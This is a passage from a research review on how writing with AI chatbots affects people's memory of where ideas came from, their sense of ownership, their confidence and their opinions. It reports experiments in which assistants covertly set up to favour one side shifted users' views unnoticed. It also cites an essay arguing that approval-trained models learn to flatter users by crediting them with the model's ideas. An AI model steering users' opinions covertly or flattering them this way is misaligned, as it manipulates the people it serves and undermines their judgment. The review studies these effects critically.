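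The model doesn't fit the data well enough for the 35% to be applied to a particular idea. The researchers first modelled answers about ideas and sentences together, but this failed to reproduce how closely the two answers about the same solution were related. Separate models came close to the average answers but still failed a check on how answers varied together. Zindulka and colleagues therefore treat the estimates as averages over very different cases. The table shows that people claimed 62% of AI ideas when they had written the sentence themselves and 21% when they had used the chatbot for the sentence too. Those two rates average about 42%, so 35% may be somewhat low even as an average.

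For the sentences, people recalled the source an estimated 62% of the time. When they guessed, they chose AI an estimated 60% of the time. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that a half-remembered idea feels like one's own, while a smooth sentence seems like something a chatbot would write. More than half of the participants said they had decided using features of the writing, such as tone, length, or British and American spelling.

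People's tendency to guess that wording came from AI is less certain than their tendency to guess that ideas were their own. The statistical model uses the same guessing probability for sentences people had never seen, and some of those contained brand names that participants said they associated with AI. For sentences they had worked on, people credited the AI with 8.5% to 21% of those they had written alone and claimed as their own 11% to 20% of those written with the chatbot, so the two mistakes were about equally common.

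### What else could explain the errors

The memory test showed participants the problem and the full sentence, but not the short idea they had entered first. They may therefore have judged where the idea came from by who they thought had written the sentence. This would give the right answer when they had done both steps alone or both with the chatbot, but the wrong one when they had used the chatbot for only one step.

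This is close to the pattern in the table, and it would also help explain why the answers about ideas and sentences were so closely related. Zindulka and colleagues advise people who rely on memory to use AI either throughout a piece of work or not at all, because accuracy was higher when people did so. But if people were judging the idea by the sentence, working consistently may have raised accuracy without improving memory, since the idea and the sentence came from the same source. Showing people the short ideas without the sentences would help settle this.

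The mistake would still matter, because people outside the laboratory are in much the same position. When her colleague asks about the memo, the planner has the finished paragraph in front of her but no longer has the chatbot's list.

A more serious problem is that using the chatbot doesn't prove that the chatbot had the idea. A participant could type "what about a deposit on bottles?", receive a tidier version, and paste "bottle deposit scheme" into the form. This would count as an idea with AI support, so "on my own" would be the wrong answer, even though the chatbot only helped her word an idea she already had. The researchers changed their label from "AI" to "withAI" to make clear that people and the chatbot had created this material together.

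We therefore can't treat the 62% as the rate at which people claim a chatbot's ideas as their own. Comparing the participants' prompts with the ideas they pasted would show how many of the ideas came from the chatbot. It is easier to interpret the opposite error, crediting AI with one's own ideas. When the chatbot was locked, participants couldn't paste anything into the form, and the researchers found no sign that they got help elsewhere, so any of those ideas they later credited to AI were almost certainly their own.

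The experiment also restricted how people used the chatbot. When entering ideas with its help, they had to paste its text and could edit it only by deleting, whereas most writers can retype and reword it. Pasting is distinctive, which might help people remember where the text came from, but it also takes little thought, so they may remember little about doing it. If rewording has the same effect as improving an idea, ordinary writers may make more false claims of authorship than these participants did.

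Finally, nobody in the experiment worked with another person. It shows that people remember the sources of ideas less accurately after using a chatbot than after working alone, but not that they forget which ideas came from a chatbot more readily than which came from a colleague. The Plymouth students claimed only 11% of the ideas they had improved, but they had to recall ideas without prompting and could leave blanks, whereas Zindulka's participants had to choose a source for every solution they recognised. The students had also heard each idea from a particular person in the room. *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* reports three experiments in which perceptual similarity, distraction and the setting in which people tried to remember all affected how often they claimed other people's responses. A chatbot presents every idea as text in the same window, so people may have fewer cues to distinguish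 its ideas. This is a reason to expect people to remember sources less accurately after working with a chatbot than with a person, but testing that would require an experiment that includes a human partner.

These weaknesses cast more doubt on the size of the problem than on its existence. People mistook the AI's ideas for their own and their own ideas for the AI's, and they were nearly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026) points out that this is a problem for any rule that relies on writers to declare their use of AI afterwards from memory.

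### Newer studies

Several other studies have tested what people remember about AI's part in a text, but most used material that people had only read. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, asked 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz. The participants read 84 trivia statements in mock screenshots of six websites, three with AI-written content and three with human-written. In a surprise test, they said which website each statement had come from.

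If people remember only that a statement came from an AI, they should attribute it to the wrong AI website more often than to a human one. Metzger and colleagues used this pattern to estimate how often people remembered the type of author when they had forgotten the exact website. The estimate was 0% for AI websites and 12% for human ones. People hardly ever remembered the exact website either, so they may have paid no attention to sources. These results are weak evidence about the planner, who chose the chatbot, typed a question to it and picked from its answers.

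Readers can miss even an explicit label. In *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 58.5% of the people given a text labelled as AI-generated said it named no source, and only about 35% correctly named ChatGPT or AI. *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) is about a different question, how reading an AI-generated police report affects people's memory of the incident.

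Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, examined people's own work but did not include a delayed memory test. They built a tool that uses language models to trace who introduced each requirement in a conversation. For example, a user might ask for a day's itinerary in Manhattan, and the chatbot might add the requirement of a rest stop after lunch. In 638 real conversations, users set most of the overall direction. But in one comparison of chat conversations, the chatbot introduced about a third of the specific requirements for writing and nearly half of those for data analysis.

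The researchers then showed ten people an analysis of their own conversations. The participants' ratings of how much they and the AI had contributed changed by nearly two points on a five-point scale. This suggests that people can misjudge how much a chatbot contributed even when they haven't had a week to forget. But the sample was small, and some participants may have changed their ratings because they trusted the analysis more than their own judgment.

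Kim and colleagues also found that users introduced many requirements themselves, but only after the chatbot had influenced them. In a small sample of these requirements, the influence most often came from users reacting to something the chatbot had produced, such as a draft. If a writer reads a chatbot's draft of a memo and decides it needs a section on costs, the idea is hers, but she might not have had it without the draft. Neither "on my own" nor "with AI support" describes the idea's origin well, even if she remembers the session perfectly.

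## Do people feel that AI-assisted text is theirs, and do they sign it?

The planner still knew where her idea came from on the day she wrote the memo, but a week later she had forgotten. Most co-writing researchers have studied people at that early stage. They ask writers right after a session how much the text feels like theirs, and a few also look at whose name the writers put on it. Writers who let a model do most of the writing often say the text isn't really theirs, but many sign it anyway.

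### Postcards from New York

Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) named this behaviour in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*. They ran two experiments with GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's, in July and December 2022, before most people had written anything with a chatbot.

In the first, 30 people imagined that they were visiting New York and produced four postcards to a friend. They wrote one alone. For another, they received an AI draft and could change up to 30 words. For a third, they chose one of three AI drafts, and for the last, they had to accept the only AI draft they were given. They then uploaded each postcard to a blog-style website through a form with an empty box for the author.

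Participants also answered "To whom should this text belong?" on a line from "me" to "AI", and mostly placed the AI-assisted postcards on the AI's side. Being able to edit the draft made them feel more in control but didn't significantly change whose text they thought it was. Yet for each kind of AI-assisted postcard, only six or seven of the 30 participants named the AI as an author, and nearly all the others gave just their own name.

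In the second experiment, 96 people each posted two ready-made postcards. The researchers told them that an AI had written one and a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written the other, though GPT-3 had written both. This time participants picked the author or authors from a menu that included "AI", "GPT-3", "Human", "Sasha" and their own name. Seventy-one credited the AI and 79 credited the human ghostwriter.

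About three-quarters of people named the AI when they were given a menu, compared with less than a quarter when they were given an empty box. The experiments differed in other ways, but Draxler and colleagues point out that the menu showed people they could name an AI. People who left the AI out when given an empty box may not have thought of it as a possible author.

Draxler and colleagues also conclude that people credit a human ghostwriter more readily than an AI, but their counts support this only weakly. The test statistic they report, 31.9, doesn't fit those counts. The statistic is the squared difference between 79 and 71, which is 64, divided by the number of people who credited one ghostwriter and not the other. At least eight people must have done that, so the statistic can't be higher than 8. *AnchoredAI* (2025) describes later work that supports the conclusion better, in which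 writers recognised what an AI had contributed but consistently gave it less credit than they gave human collaborators.

### Signing without forgetting

The postcard writers knew where the texts came from but did not name the AI as an author. This was not a memory error, because they posted each text soon after the system showed it to them, and most said that it belonged to the AI. In the second experiment, the correlation between feeling that a text belonged to the AI and naming the AI as an author was only 0.24.

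Some of their reasons concerned what a byline means. One participant called the AI "just a tool to say what the writer wants to say", and another compared it to Word or Google Docs, which nobody credits. Others were closer to concealment. One person worried that friends would be offended to learn that the sender hadn't made the effort to write.

Postcards may encourage the first kind of reasoning. People who sign a shop-bought birthday card are saying who sent it, not who wrote the verse. People who put their name on an exam essay are claiming to have written it, so we can't assume that they would sign an AI-assisted essay as readily. The participants also hadn't been to New York, and no friend was going to receive the card.

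The right fix depends on whether the person has misremembered who wrote the text. A menu that lists "AI" can prompt people who know that a model wrote the text to credit it. It would do little for the planner a week later, because she would honestly choose her own name.

### What makes a text feel like one's own

A writer who prompts a model can contribute almost nothing or nearly the whole text. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) tested how much the size of this contribution affects the writer's sense of ownership. Thirty-one people produced stories of 150 to 200 words about three given nouns. They wrote one story alone, and for the others they wrote prompts of a set length for GPT-3.5. Software scored how similar in meaning each prompt was to the finished story, and identical texts would score 1.

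| What the person wrote | Similarity to the story | Ownership (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt of about 3 words | 0.27 | 1.80 |
| A prompt of 50–100 words | 0.43 | 3.90 |
| A prompt of 150–200 words | 0.59 | 4.57 |
| The story itself | 1 | 6.29 |

People felt more ownership the more they wrote, but this levelled off in a second experiment with 34 people. Ownership scores stayed between 4.5 and 4.7 for all prompts of 150 words or more, even when the prompt was longer than the story the model produced. Stories people wrote without the model scored 6.19. Apparently people don't feel that a story is fully theirs when a model has reworded it, even if they supplied as many words as it contains.

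The length of the suggestions matters too. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which sentence-length suggestions didn't improve the writing. Paragraph-length suggestions improved the writing and sped it up, but writers felt less ownership and satisfaction.

Writers seem to feel less ownership of a text even when AI gives them only short suggestions that they asked for. In *Who Owns the Text?*, 176 people wrote an email alone, a proposal with an AI that offered one sentence at a time on request, and a cover letter with the same kind of help from "Emma", an AI writing coach. On a seven-point scale, they rated their ownership of the proposal about 1.0 point lower than their ownership of the email, and the cover letter about 0.85 points lower. Part of the gap may come from the type of document, since everyone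 wrote the email without help and the other two with it.

People also seem to feel more ownership when they write the first draft themselves. *PeerPen* (2026) reports on a tool for people who answer posts in online mental health support groups. One participant felt most secure about ownership when writing a reply first and then using the AI to strengthen it. Two others said they were only cleaning up the system's text. Another felt that a reply, however good, wasn't their own because they hadn't written it.

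People can feel in control of a text after making quite small changes. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), one participant felt "obviously still in control" after deleting a few sentences. Deleting sentences gives a writer control over what stays in, but it doesn't show who wrote the rest.

Studies seem to conflict on whether personalising the AI makes people feel more ownership of the text. In *Who Owns the Text?*, half the participants supplied a sample of their writing, and the AI imitated its style. These participants rated their ownership about 0.43 points higher than the others did. Draxler and colleagues had found no such increase when they trained GPT-3 on people's own writing, though they had only 15 people in each group and told everyone that the drafts were personalised.

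In *AI Personalization Paradox*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that personalisation lowered writers' sense of ownership. Forty-six people read two articles with opposing views, then wrote an argumentative essay with help from GPT-4.1. For one group, the model drew only on passages they had highlighted, and for the other it drew on the full articles. Ownership averaged 3.7 out of 7 in the first group and 4.8 in the second.

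The studies personalised different things, which probably explains much of the conflict. The highlights determined the model's sources, not its style. Participants whose highlights fed the model marked 45% of the text, against 5% in the other group, and then made about a third as many edits to their essays. Qin and colleagues suspect that they highlighted to give the AI material rather than to understand the articles.

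### Essays their writers couldn't quote

A much-debated study by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, also found that people felt low ownership of essays they wrote with AI. Fifty-four people from universities around Boston each wrote three essays over four months, with 20 minutes per essay. Eighteen could use only ChatGPT, 18 could use a search engine with its AI answers turned off, and 18 had no tools. The researchers recorded participants' brain activity and interviewed them after each essay. The ChatGPT group reported the least ownership, and the group without tools reported the most.

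ChatGPT users also struggled to quote from essays they had finished minutes earlier. After the first session, 15 of the 18 reported difficulty and none gave a correct quotation. By the third session, six still couldn't do it. The others may have improved partly because they had learned to expect the question.

In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the study needed about 159 participants. They also criticise it for reporting one quotation result in opposite directions in two places, and for not properly explaining how the researchers matched quotations to essays. ChatGPT's sentences may have been more complex and so harder to recite. Search-engine users quoted about as well as people without tools, which counts against the idea that relying on any outside tool weakens memory.

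Their most useful point about authorship is that the ChatGPT users may have reported less ownership because they had created less of the essay. Kosmyna and colleagues themselves describe the group's work in the third session as mostly copying and pasting, with minimal editing. Someone who pastes in an essay and says that it isn't really hers is correct. If she can't quote it, she hasn't necessarily forgotten its source, because she can forget a sentence and still know that ChatGPT wrote it.

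### Does effort make ownership more accurate?

A feeling of ownership can't be true or false in the way that a claim about who wrote a text can. Some writers in *From Use to Oversight* (2026) said a text was theirs because it contained their ideas, and others because they had done the writing themselves. Two people could do the same work and give different ratings without either being wrong. But we can still ask whether people feel more ownership when they have contributed more.

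People often feel that AI-assisted text is theirs, and they often sign it. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) cites a study that found that users felt more ownership of a text the more of it they had written. However, *Authorship Drift* (2026) notes that few studies have examined both what people feel they contributed and what they actually did.

Qin and colleagues measured how much of each essay the AI wrote and how much credit writers gave themselves and the AI. In the group whose highlights fed the model, 92% of the words in the average essay came from the AI unchanged, compared with 71% in the other group. The first group gave themselves less credit (4.6 out of 7, against 5.4), consistent with their smaller share of the words. But both groups gave the AI about the same credit, despite the difference in its share.

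We can't conclude that people whose essays were 92% AI text exaggerated when they rated their own contribution at or above the midpoint of 4. The questions also covered ideas and organisation, and a word count doesn't measure their choices about what to argue and which suggestions to use.

The experiment in *Who Owns the Text?* gives a clearer example of people feeling more ownership while contributing less. When the AI imitated their style, they felt more ownership of the text, but the AI's share of it also rose by about five percentage points, from roughly 30%. Another explanation for the increased ownership is that these participants had provided a sample of their own writing, which may have made them feel more invested.

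Joshi and Vogel studied effort more closely in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*. Participants who wrote a prompt of fewer than 150 words had to do extra work before the AI would produce a story, and shorter prompts required more of it. In one version they held down the submit button for up to a minute, and in another they moved a slider up and down as many as 225 times.

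The 29 participants' median ownership score was 28 out of 100 with an ordinary button, 41 when they had to hold the button down, and 47.5 with the slider. People also wrote longer prompts with the last two, so some of the increase may have been justified. But ownership correlated only weakly (0.28) with the length of the prompt and with its similarity to the story, and more strongly (0.5) with mental demand. One participant felt a slightly deeper connection to the story after using the slider because "I sort of had to work for it".

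Moving a slider adds nothing to a story. If it makes the story feel more like one's own, effort can strengthen the sense of ownership without making it more accurate, much as squeezing a handgrip led Preston and Wegner's students to claim anagrams that their partners had solved. The slider experiment doesn't quite prove this, because the slider also encouraged people to think harder about their prompts. Everyone also used the ordinary button first, so practice may have played a part. A cleaner test would give everyone the same prompt and have only half of them move the slider.

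In a follow-up with 30 new people, an AI suggested details they might add while they wrote their prompts, such as how the characters' relationship affected the story. With the held button or the slider, they wrote over 100 words more than the first group had, and the stories resembled their prompts more closely. Their sense of ownership was not significantly higher, but the groups were small and median ownership with the held button rose from 41 to 59, so the study could have missed a real increase.

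Together, the studies suggest that effort makes people's sense of ownership more accurate when they put that effort into the content. A writer who works out a plot and puts it in the prompt feels more ownership and has good reason to. But the feeling seems to depend on how hard the work felt as well as on what it added, so a designer could strengthen it by making a tool more tiring to use.

### Disowned today, claimed next week

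Studies have found both that people say AI-assisted text isn't theirs and that people claim an AI's ideas as their own a few days later. These findings mostly come from different ways of working. The postcard writers and many of the ChatGPT users took whole texts from the AI. In the one-week memory experiment, people were most likely to claim an AI idea when they had written it up themselves.

People may therefore find it easiest to remember the source of the text that feels least like their own. Doing more of the writing themselves seems to increase both their sense of ownership and the risk that they will claim the model's ideas as their own.

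The two kinds of study also differ in scope, since an ownership rating usually covers a whole text and the memory test covered single ideas. A writer may give a proposal a low ownership rating because the phrasing sounds nothing like her, and later claim its central idea because she remembers arguing for it.

No published study seems to have measured writers' sense of ownership on the day and later asked them where each idea came from. Kosmyna and colleagues came close in a fourth session, when 18 participants returned and switched conditions. Former ChatGPT users now wrote without it on a topic they had already covered with its help. They reused phrases from their earlier sessions, and the study describes their sense of ownership as split. Perhaps some recognised that part of the material wasn't originally theirs, but the interviewers asked about the essay as a whole, not the source of particular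 ideas.

Draxler and colleagues came closer when they tested whether the 30 people in their first experiment could still tell, two days after posting their postcards, which texts they had written, edited, chosen or simply received. The researchers treated this as a side question and put the results in a supplement. The test also concerned whole postcards, and in most cases the writers had done little or nothing to develop the AI's ideas.

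A fuller study would record who introduced each idea, have writers rate how much it felt like theirs that day, and ask them a week later who had introduced it. If writers most often mistook the AI's ideas for their own when those ideas had felt most like theirs, then tools designed to increase feelings of ownership could make people worse at identifying what the AI had contributed.

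## Can users tell when a model has shaped their conclusions?

The planner was wrong about where one idea came from. Someone who writes with a model might also change her opinion and believe she did so unaided. Showing this takes separate evidence that the model changed the text, that it changed the writer's later opinion, and that the writer didn't notice the cause. Researchers have tested all three claims, using writing assistants they had secretly set up to favour one side of an argument.

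### An assistant with an opinion

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a mock Reddit post asking whether social media is good for society. About a third of them wrote alone. The others had an assistant running GPT-3, which suggested a continuation in grey text whenever they paused. They could accept its suggestions word by word. Without telling the writers, the researchers added an instruction to the text before it reached the model. In one group, the instruction was to explain why social media was good, and in another, why it was bad.

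Another 500 people then judged the posts sentence by sentence. Compared with people who wrote alone, writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media was good, and writers with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it was bad.

Some writers may have accepted suggestions just to finish quickly. The researchers scored posts from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good). Among people who took less than 160 seconds, the assistant moved the average score by 0.38 towards its side. Among those who took four to six minutes, it still moved the average by 0.20, so haste explains only part of the change. Most writers also did not simply accept whatever the assistant suggested. They wrote 63% of their sentences without using any suggestion, and only 11.5% of their sentences were suggestions accepted whole.

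The writers then took a survey. Among those with the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Both effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the researchers had assigned the assistants at random, so there is good reason to think the assistants caused them.

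Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask people what they had thought before the task, because stating a view beforehand might have committed them to it. The assistant had affected these answers too, by about 14% of a standard deviation. The effect is small, but it suggests that some writers remembered their new opinion as the one they had held all along.

The experiment had no group that read the same arguments without an assistant, so good arguments alone may have changed the writers' minds.

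### Is it just the arguments?

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four colleagues addressed this in a larger follow-up, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing. One group wrote alone, another used a GPT-3.5 assistant whose suggestions favoured testing, and a third read a list of the model's arguments before writing without the assistant. On a five-point scale, people who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who had written alone. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list.

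The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% of assisted writers who accepted none of the suggested words. Any differences between these writers and the others probably don't explain the result. In the 2023 experiment, writers who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, the writers who accepted nothing would have started out further from the assistant's position than average, which would make the shift look smaller than it was.

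In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had set up GPT-4 to lean liberal or conservative, depending on the topic. The opinions of people who used it moved towards its position, while those of people who wrote alone did not. This is the best evidence that co-writing can change a writer's opinion, because the researchers had recorded what each person thought beforehand. They measured only the short-term effect, so the opinions may have shifted back later.

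### What the writers noticed

Most writers did not notice that the assistant was one-sided. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of its full-sentence suggestions supported the side the researchers had chosen. Only 10% of the writers who probably agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who probably disagreed, said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. In the follow-up, roughly three-quarters of assisted writers called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

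It is harder to show that people failed to notice a change in themselves. Jakesch and colleagues asked writers whether the assistant had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument. About 34% of the writers who shared the assistant's view said yes, as did about 20% of those who didn't share it. The researchers conclude that people were often unaware of the assistant's influence.

But the shift in opinion was an average, so it doesn't show who changed. The share of people who called social media good rose by 10 percentage points, which could happen if one writer in ten changed her answer and the rest kept theirs. More than one in ten said that the assistant had influenced them, so many of those who denied it may have been right. Most participants in the follow-up also denied any influence, but the same difficulty applies. Its second experiment recorded people's earlier opinions, so researchers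 could check whether those who moved furthest were also the ones who denied being influenced.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some people beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others just after they had written. Both groups' views shifted as much as those of people who received no warning. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Like the facilitators who suspected only other facilitators, a writer who thinks the suggestions are balanced may see no reason to apply the warning to her own essay.

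### Defending answers one didn't give

Research on choice blindness suggests that users may have little trouble defending an opinion that came from an assistant. In these experiments, people make a choice, the researchers secretly swap it for another, and many people then explain why they chose the option they had rejected.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did this with moral opinions. They gave people a paper survey on general principles and current controversies, used a magic trick to reverse two of each person's answers, and then asked them to discuss the answers on the page. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two. Many gave coherent, unequivocal arguments for the opposite of what they had said moments before.

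The effect also occurs with party politics. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's survey answers so that the answers put them in the opposite political camp, and people noticed no more than 22% of the changes (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013).

Participants in these experiments saw what looked like their own answer and found reasons for it, without anyone having to persuade them. *Depolarizing American voters*, a similar study in the United States, suggests that people interpret their own survey responses by inferring why they must have given them. In co-writing, a writer could similarly accept a sentence against standardized testing, see it in her own essay, and conclude that she is against testing. Williams-Ceci offers this as one possible explanation for the shift in opinion. Another is that people adjust their opinions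 to avoid contradicting what they have written. A third is that the suggestions make one side's arguments come to mind more easily.

Choice blindness shows that a writer can fluently defend an opinion she didn't hold an hour ago. A teacher who questions a student about an essay can therefore find out whether the student understands the argument, but not whether the student came up with it.

The comparison with co-writing is limited because the survey participants saw a false record of their own answers, whereas an assistant's suggestions are recognizable as suggestions, at least until the writer accepts them. The idea that writers infer their opinions from their own text also doesn't easily explain why people's opinions shifted when they had accepted no suggestions, unless the suggestions affected the sentences they wrote themselves.

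People may also have some sense that an altered answer isn't theirs. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar study in Argentina. People were less confident about altered answers than about unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the change. Unlike the Swedish voters, they didn't change their voting intentions. In the one-week memory experiment, however, people's confidence was almost no use as a warning.

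### Taking outside knowledge for one's own

People can also be wrong about how much they know. Before chatbots became common, psychologists studied this with internet search. In nine experiments published in 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil asked people questions such as how a zipper works. Half looked up the answers online, and the other half received the same answers without searching. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without help. The searchers gave themselves higher ratings, even when their search had turned up nothing useful. Eliseev and Marsh replicated the basic result in four experiments, reported in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (2023).

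Adrian Ward of the University of Texas at Austin reported eight more experiments in 2021 (summarised in Reynolds 2021, *We mistake information we've googled for our own knowledge*). People answered general knowledge questions from memory or with Google. Those who had used Google became more confident in their own memory and expected to do better on a second test without Google, but they did no better.

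This may happen partly because a high score makes people feel clever. *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* (Sanchez, 2022) describes an experiment in which Ward told some people who had worked alone that they had got eight out of ten right. Those who believed him were about as confident in their memory as the Google users. The Google users seem to have taken their scores as a measure of their own ability, even though they had help.

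Ward found two ways to remove the effect. In one experiment, people had to write down their own answer before searching. In another, the search results took 25 seconds to appear, which gave people time to realize they didn't know the answer. In both cases, people no longer rated themselves more highly after using Google. Naaman told Science News that he takes a similar precaution with AI, writing down his own thoughts first so he knows "the seed" is his.

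Ward's last experiment tested source memory directly. People answered 50 questions from memory, with Google or from a Wikipedia page, and later said where each answer had come from. Google users were more likely than Wikipedia users to think they had known an answer they had looked up. Ward suggests that sifting through a page reminds people that the answer came from elsewhere. A chatbot usually gives the answer directly, so it may be more like Google in this respect, although Ward didn't test one.

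Researchers have mostly asked people how well they did with a language model's help. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They got about 13 right, around three more than people who had taken the test without AI, but thought they had got about 17. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately.

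A second study, with 452 people, included a group without AI and offered participants a bonus for estimating their scores accurately. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people with ChatGPT still overestimated their scores. In the group without AI, the weakest performers overestimated most, as psychologists usually find. With ChatGPT, strong and weak performers overestimated by similar amounts. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most users gave the model only one prompt per question, and often pasted in the question and accepted the answer.

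These people were wrong about their scores, but they hadn't necessarily mistaken ChatGPT's knowledge for their own. Someone who copies ChatGPT's answers and thinks it is right 17 times out of 20 will expect to score 17. If she scores lower, she has overestimated ChatGPT rather than herself. To tell these two errors apart, researchers would have to ask people how many questions they could have answered alone.

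Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, came closer by asking people separately about their confidence in themselves and in the AI. Participants planned events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. In the second of two studies, the researchers randomly chose which of the 300 participants received AI advice. The advice raised people's confidence in themselves as well as in the AI. People who relied on it wrote more detailed plans but often missed an important step that the researchers had removed from each AI plan. However, the question about themselves was "How confident were you in planning this event?", and a person could reasonably feel more confident planning an event with help.

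Newer results are mixed. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), students who used an ordinary chatbot felt they understood the material well but learned the least. Students judged their understanding most accurately with a version that had them write explanations to their future selves. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a study in which people with AI advice admitted they didn't know an answer 3% of the time, compared with 44% for people without it. They were also less accurate (9% against 27%), so the advice must often have been wrong. Offering money to people with AI advice raised their rate of admitting they didn't know to only 8% and their accuracy to only 16%.

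On the other hand, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found no overconfidence when 704 learners predicted their scores on a final test. On average, learners scored higher than they had predicted, by 0.93 points without AI and 0.53 points with an ordinary AI assistant. The gap between predicted and actual scores did not differ significantly among the five groups.

The evidence that people mistake outside knowledge for their own is therefore stronger for search engines than for language models. The essay *Dead Cognitions* (2026) argues that we should expect the problem to be worse with chatbots. It uses the term "attribution laundering" for cases in which a chatbot produces an idea and makes the user feel that it was hers. According to the essay, users like to receive credit, so training a model on their approval teaches it to give them credit, and they become less able to notice this happening.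 The worry is plausible, but the essay doesn't test it. The argument also explains only one of the two errors that Zindulka and colleagues found, since people also credited the AI with their own ideas.

### Counting one source twice

Forgetting where a belief came from can also make a person overestimate the support for it. Suppose the planner asks a chatbot why the town's streets flood, and it answers that the drains are blocked. A month later, she remembers this as her own conclusion. She asks the same chatbot whether blocked drains are the main cause, and it says yes. She now thinks that she and the chatbot reached the same view independently, when both times the view came from the chatbot.

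We can work out how much difference this makes. Suppose she starts with no idea whether blocked drains are the cause, so the odds are even. Suppose also that the chatbot endorses 75% of true explanations and 25% of false ones. Its endorsement is then three times as likely if the explanation is true, so it should multiply her odds by three:

1 × 3 = 3, or odds of 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%.

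If she takes the chatbot's later agreement for a second, independent opinion, she multiplies by three again:

3 × 3 = 9, or odds of 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90%.

But if the chatbot gives the same answer for the same reasons, its agreement is not new evidence, and she should stay at 75%. The right figure may lie in between, because a model can answer differently when asked again. Suppose it repeats its earlier answer half the time and otherwise answers independently. The chance that it agrees again is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875 if the explanation is true, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 if it is false. Its agreement should multiply her odds by 0.875 / 0.625 = 1.4, which brings her to about 81%.

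These numbers are invented, and the agreement could be weaker evidence than they suggest. If she mentions blocked drains in her question, the chatbot may be echoing her.

A person who remembers the source can make the same mistake, since people don't always ask whether two opinions are independent. But she can correct it if she thinks about it. Someone who has forgotten the source can't, because as far as she knows there are two sources.

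The opposite memory error leads to too little confidence. If the planner had worked out the drains for herself and later thought the chatbot had told her, she would dismiss its agreement as repetition when it was a real second opinion, and stay at 75% when she could have been more confident.

The argument combines an experimental finding, that people forget which ideas came from a model, with a point about probability. The experiments described here don't show how often people count the model's agreement twice. That would depend on how often they return to the same model with a conclusion they got from it.

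### When does a borrowed conclusion become one's own?

One could object that people get most of their beliefs from teachers, books and colleagues, and forget which came from where. Few people can say who told them that smoking causes cancer, but they know that it does, and it would be odd to say that the belief isn't theirs because someone else thought of it first.

The reply is right that forgetting a source does no harm by itself. The planner was still entitled to her 75% after forgetting the chatbot, and she went wrong only when she counted its agreement as new evidence. Someone might likewise hear a rumour from a colleague, forget who told her, and feel surer when the colleague repeats it.

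But writing with an assistant differs from reading a book. We would expect a book to persuade people through its arguments. In the follow-up's first experiment, the assistant changed people's opinions more than a list of the same arguments did, so something else about the assistant seems to have added to the arguments' effect. People may, for example, have read the suggestions more carefully than the list, which would be harmless. They may also have adopted a view because they had found themselves writing it, which is not a reason to think it true.

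Books and colleagues also tend to differ from one another, so their agreement is some evidence that they are right. But millions of people may use the same model, which makes agreement among them weaker evidence. When the planner's colleague also blames the drains, he may have asked the same chatbot, and neither of them can tell from the other's opinion whether it came from the chatbot.

A conclusion seems to become a person's own when she endorses it after reflection, wherever it came from. But that reflection must involve more than being able to give reasons, because people in choice blindness experiments gave good reasons for answers they had rejected minutes earlier.

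A stricter test is whether she would keep the conclusion if she knew how she had reached it. Most of what people learn from books would pass. The follow-up may not show that its participants' opinions would. Those who learned after writing that the assistant was biased kept their new opinions, but the researchers had told them about the bias in general terms, and most thought it hadn't affected them, so they may have seen no reason to reconsider.

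A person would need to know more to reflect on the change. Suppose the researchers had shown her that she opposed the death penalty a month ago and now supports it, along with the suggestions she saw in between. If she went back over the arguments on both sides and still supported it, it is hard to see why the opinion wouldn't be hers, even though a model had started her thinking.

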